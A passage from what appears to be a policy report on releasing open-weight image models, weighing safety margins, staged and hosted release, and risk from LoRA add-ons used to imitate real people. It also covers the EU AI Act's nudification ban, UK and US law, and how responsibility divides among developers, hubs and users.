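A developer can also allow for later gains by adding a safety margin to its test results. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included such a margin for language models, meant to detect dangerous abilities before a model fully developed them.

Using the same margin for every task would block useful models. Later training raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's pose accuracy by 15.5 points, which mostly helps users such as illustrators and animators. A rule against publishing any model likely to gain 15 points would have blocked its release because of this harmless improvement. Limiting margins to tasks with a clear potential for harm makes more sense.

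Likeness is a difficult case because the same method can teach a model the user's own face or an ex-partner's. A margin for expected gains can help predict how good the imitations will become, but not how many users will have consent from the person they imitate.

Others prefer to widen access in stages. Irene Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes a range of options between fully closed and fully open, including hosted access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing larger versions over about nine months. According to NTIA, staged release allows time for safety research and for risks to become apparent before access widens.

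A hosted trial shows a developer what people type and upload. A trial of FLUX.1 Kontext could have shown how often people tried to undress someone in a photograph. A hosted trial of the first Stable Diffusion would have revealed much less about DreamBooth, because customers who can only send prompts can't retrain the model.

The developer could let customers fine-tune the model on its servers, which would show what they want to add and how well it works. But people planning abuse would probably avoid uploading their training pictures to a company that could inspect them. Giving the weights to selected researchers would allow more realistic tests, but they could leak. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA language model in March 2023 as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

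Child-protection groups want both developers and hubs to help prevent abuse. *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), from Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, asks developers to remove abuse material from training data and test models before release. It also asks companies that host or index models to stop spreading models made for abuse.

The evidence supports asking both developers and hubs to act, because neither developers nor a single hub can solve the problem alone. Data filtering did not protect open-weight models in Creţu and colleagues' tests, and models that Civitai deleted reappeared on Hugging Face. Hosted tools also need attention, since Stan reports that only 3% of the image tools that AI Forensics audited on Hugging Face had any moderation.

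### What a developer can choose

A developer can publish everything at once, which leaves all add-ons possible. The table shows what the main alternatives would have changed in past cases.

| Choice | Add-ons it could have affected | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Delay FLUX.1 by a month | Known kinds, such as LoRAs and ControlNets, which testers could have tried first | Methods invented later |
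| Hold back all the weights | All community add-ons for that model, as with Qwen-Image-2.0 at its launch | Add-ons for other models |
| Hold back one component or size | Add-ons that depend on that component or size | Anything outsiders can rebuild cheaply |
| Restrict the licence | Add-ons that businesses sell or run as a service | LoRAs that people train and use at home |
| Fund monitoring and takedowns | Likeness LoRAs on public hubs | Files that people keep or share privately |

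Delaying a release is most useful when add-on methods already exist and testers use the extra time to try them. A month would have been enough to test several kinds of add-ons with FLUX.1. Waiting six months to release the first Stable Diffusion would have given testers time to try DreamBooth, but probably not ControlNet, because its inventors built it using the published weights.

Holding back a component works only if outsiders can't easily replace it. Stability AI could have withheld its depth version of Stable Diffusion 2, but outsiders could soon have replaced it with a ControlNet. Black Forest Labs published only distilled versions of FLUX.1, which held up further training of [schnell] but barely slowed LoRAs for [dev].

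Holding back the largest version can do more to prevent misuse, because training a comparable model costs far more than training an adapter. But it also leaves businesses and researchers with a weaker model to build on. If the smaller version already makes convincing likenesses with a LoRA, withholding the larger one does little to prevent imitation.

FLUX.1 [dev] had a restrictive licence, but users still made many LoRAs of real people for it. Licences have more influence over companies that offer add-ons through online services.

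Monitoring works best against public files. Black Forest Labs watches for misuse in the open developer community as well as on its own services, may ban developers who break its rules, and runs an email hotline. It has joined the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which gives it access to digital fingerprints of over 2.7 million known abuse images, according to *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). These fingerprints help keep known images out of the training data, but they can't identify an abusive LoRA.

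### An invented decision

The developer of the hypothetical model in the previous section wanted to know how easily people could use it to imitate a private person. The model scored 20 out of 100 on its own and 65 with the specialists' add-ons. The developer adds 10 points for methods not yet invented, giving a forecast of 75. The forecast for a smaller version of the model is 65.

People can already reach a score of 60 with an older open-weight model and its add-ons. Comparing this with the new model's score of 20 without add-ons would wrongly suggest that the release adds no risk. With add-ons, both models exceed the developer's limit of 50, so the limit alone isn't enough to decide whether to release the new one.

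The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year try to make abusive images with the older model, each targeting a different victim, and that the score is the percentage who succeed. Making the task easier would lead more people to try. If the developer hosts the new model, 20 more people a year get past the service's filters.

| Option | Attempts with open weights | Success rate | People harmed per year | Increase from today | Users who benefit |
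|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release nothing | 1,000 | 60% | 600 | – | 0 |
| Host the full model only | 1,000 | 60% | 620 | 20 | 140,000 |
| Host the full model and publish the small one | 1,100 | 65% | 735 | 135 | 190,000 |
| Publish the full model | 1,400 | 75% | 1,050 | 450 | 200,000 |

If the developer publishes the full model, the higher success rate alone accounts for 150 of the additional victims (1,000 × (75% − 60%) = 150). The other 300 come from the 400 additional attempts, which a test of likeness quality alone would not measure.

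Publishing the full model instead of the small one harms 315 more people a year and benefits only 10,000 more users, so it looks hard to justify. The choice between publishing the small model and only hosting the full one is closer. Publishing the small model harms 115 more people but benefits 50,000 more users, who may need to work offline or train on confidential pictures. No formula can determine how many users' convenience or income would justify one more victim.

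The developer could start by hosting the full model, test the small one with add-ons in the meantime, and publish the small one later if the results are good. If it published the small model first, it couldn't withdraw it after bad test results.

The baseline could also change. If a rival published an equivalent of the full model first, 1,050 people a year would be harmed whatever this developer did. Its own release might then add almost no risk, even though 450 more people a year would be harmed than before. The developer should therefore also report the fixed-date comparison and ask whether its plans are encouraging rivals to publish.

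### EU rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems. SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models* summarises the Commission's guidelines, under which text-to-image models can count as general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, among other duties.

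Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the duties. To qualify, they must not monetise the model, and its parameters, architecture and usage information must be public, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A non-commercial licence, such as the one for FLUX.2 [dev], probably doesn't qualify as open-source. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, a category for the most advanced or influential models. Providers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks.

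The duties have applied since August 2025. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, they became enforceable for new models in August 2026 and will become enforceable for older ones in August 2027. The ordinary duties don't require a developer to test its model with add-ons attached.

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model may become a provider too, particularly if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the first Stable Diffusion, that would be about 50,000 A100-hours, while even the more demanding ControlNets took only 600. The threshold therefore excludes nearly all the add-ons that changed what image models could do.

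### The EU ban on nudification tools

On 2 December 2026, the EU began to apply a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material (CSAM) or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new provisions. A provider may not supply a system in either of these cases:

- Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
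- The material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A user breaks the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a company with a turnover of €1 million would pay at most €70,000.

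It is unclear whether the ban covers weights published without software to run them. The ban applies to AI systems, which the Act lists separately from general-purpose models (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026) notes that the Act's usual open-source exemption doesn't apply to prohibited systems, but that it isn't obvious whether the ban covers distributing weights.

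The introduction to the amending law gives some reason to think open releases could be covered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says that corrective measures should take into account how a system is released, such as through an open-source release. It also lists data cleaning and refusal training as possible safeguards, both of which developers apply before they publish any weights. A developer that publishes weights with ready-to-run software therefore seems more likely to fall under the ban than one that publishes only the weights.

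In the second case, whether a developer must account for ecosystem uplift may depend on what legally counts as a significant technical modification. Training a LoRA changes how a model behaves, but loading one that someone else trained may take a few clicks. If loading a LoRA counts as significant, the developer could meet its legal duty by making the unmodified model safe. Otherwise, the developer may also have to consider what people can do with existing adapters.

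Alexandersson writes that someone who makes a LoRA adapter for undressing people counts as a provider. Köver (2026) likewise says in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, is liable for the result. The group AlgorithmWatch had warned that making open-source developers liable for every possible misuse by others could stifle research and strengthen the largest companies.

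These are commentators' readings, not court rulings. An undressing app built from a base model and a LoRA is clearly an AI system. A LoRA file alone is harder to classify because it does nothing until someone combines it with a model. A likeness LoRA is even harder, because its maker may intend only harmless pictures, but another person may combine it with a model that produces sexual content.

The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* announces draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until 8 January 2027. The guidelines could settle some of these questions. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can complain to the authorities or go to court.

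The European Union says its ban on CSAM tools should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence. The ban on intimate images excludes cartoonish depictions and nudes that don't show an identifiable person, so most of the anime adapters on Civitai probably fall outside that ban.

### The UK and the United States

Britain's new offence for tools designed to make CSAM could apply to people who make or download abusive adapters, but it is not aimed at developers whose general models other people misuse.

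The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence to make a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to make one. These offences apply regardless of the tool used.

US federal law also focuses mainly on images. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Websites that host users' content must remove a reported image within 48 hours, but this duty doesn't extend to the LoRA that produced it.

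Some states go further on sexual images of adults. A California law passed in 2025, for example, lets victims sue businesses that knowingly help deepfake pornography services operate.

### Who should be responsible for what?

Kapoor and colleagues note that the division of responsibility between developers and users of open-weight models is unclear. They recommend that developers say which safety practices they carry out themselves and which they leave to others. For an image model, that could mean stating whether testers tried the model with LoRAs attached and whether the safety results depend on users running a filter.

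It seems fairest to base responsibility on what each party could know and control:

| Party | What it can control | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model developer | Training data, safeguards, tests, and when and how to publish | Gains it could reasonably have foreseen and tested |
| Add-on maker | The purpose, the training pictures and whether to share the file | Building abusive tools or copying someone's likeness without consent |
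| Model hub | Uploads, search results, hosted tools and payments | Screening files, acting on reports and limiting copies |
| User | The person depicted, the prompt and what happens to the picture | Making or sharing abusive images |

The developer's share of responsibility should grow as methods become better known. A company releasing a model in December 2026 knows that people will train likeness LoRAs for it within days, so it should measure how convincing the likenesses would be and weigh the result before publishing. The company still isn't responsible for every abusive image, since the add-on maker and the user make their own choices.

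Model hubs are well placed to act because one removal can affect thousands of later downloads. Yet when the ban took effect, the European Commission sent its requests for information to Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta. Those requests do little about adapters downloaded directly from hubs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to provide a way to report illegal content, but a moderator may struggle to judge a likeness LoRA from a report because the file looks the same whether or not the person consented. A hub could instead require proof of consent before anyone uploads a model of a real private person, which would put the burden on the uploader rather than the victim.
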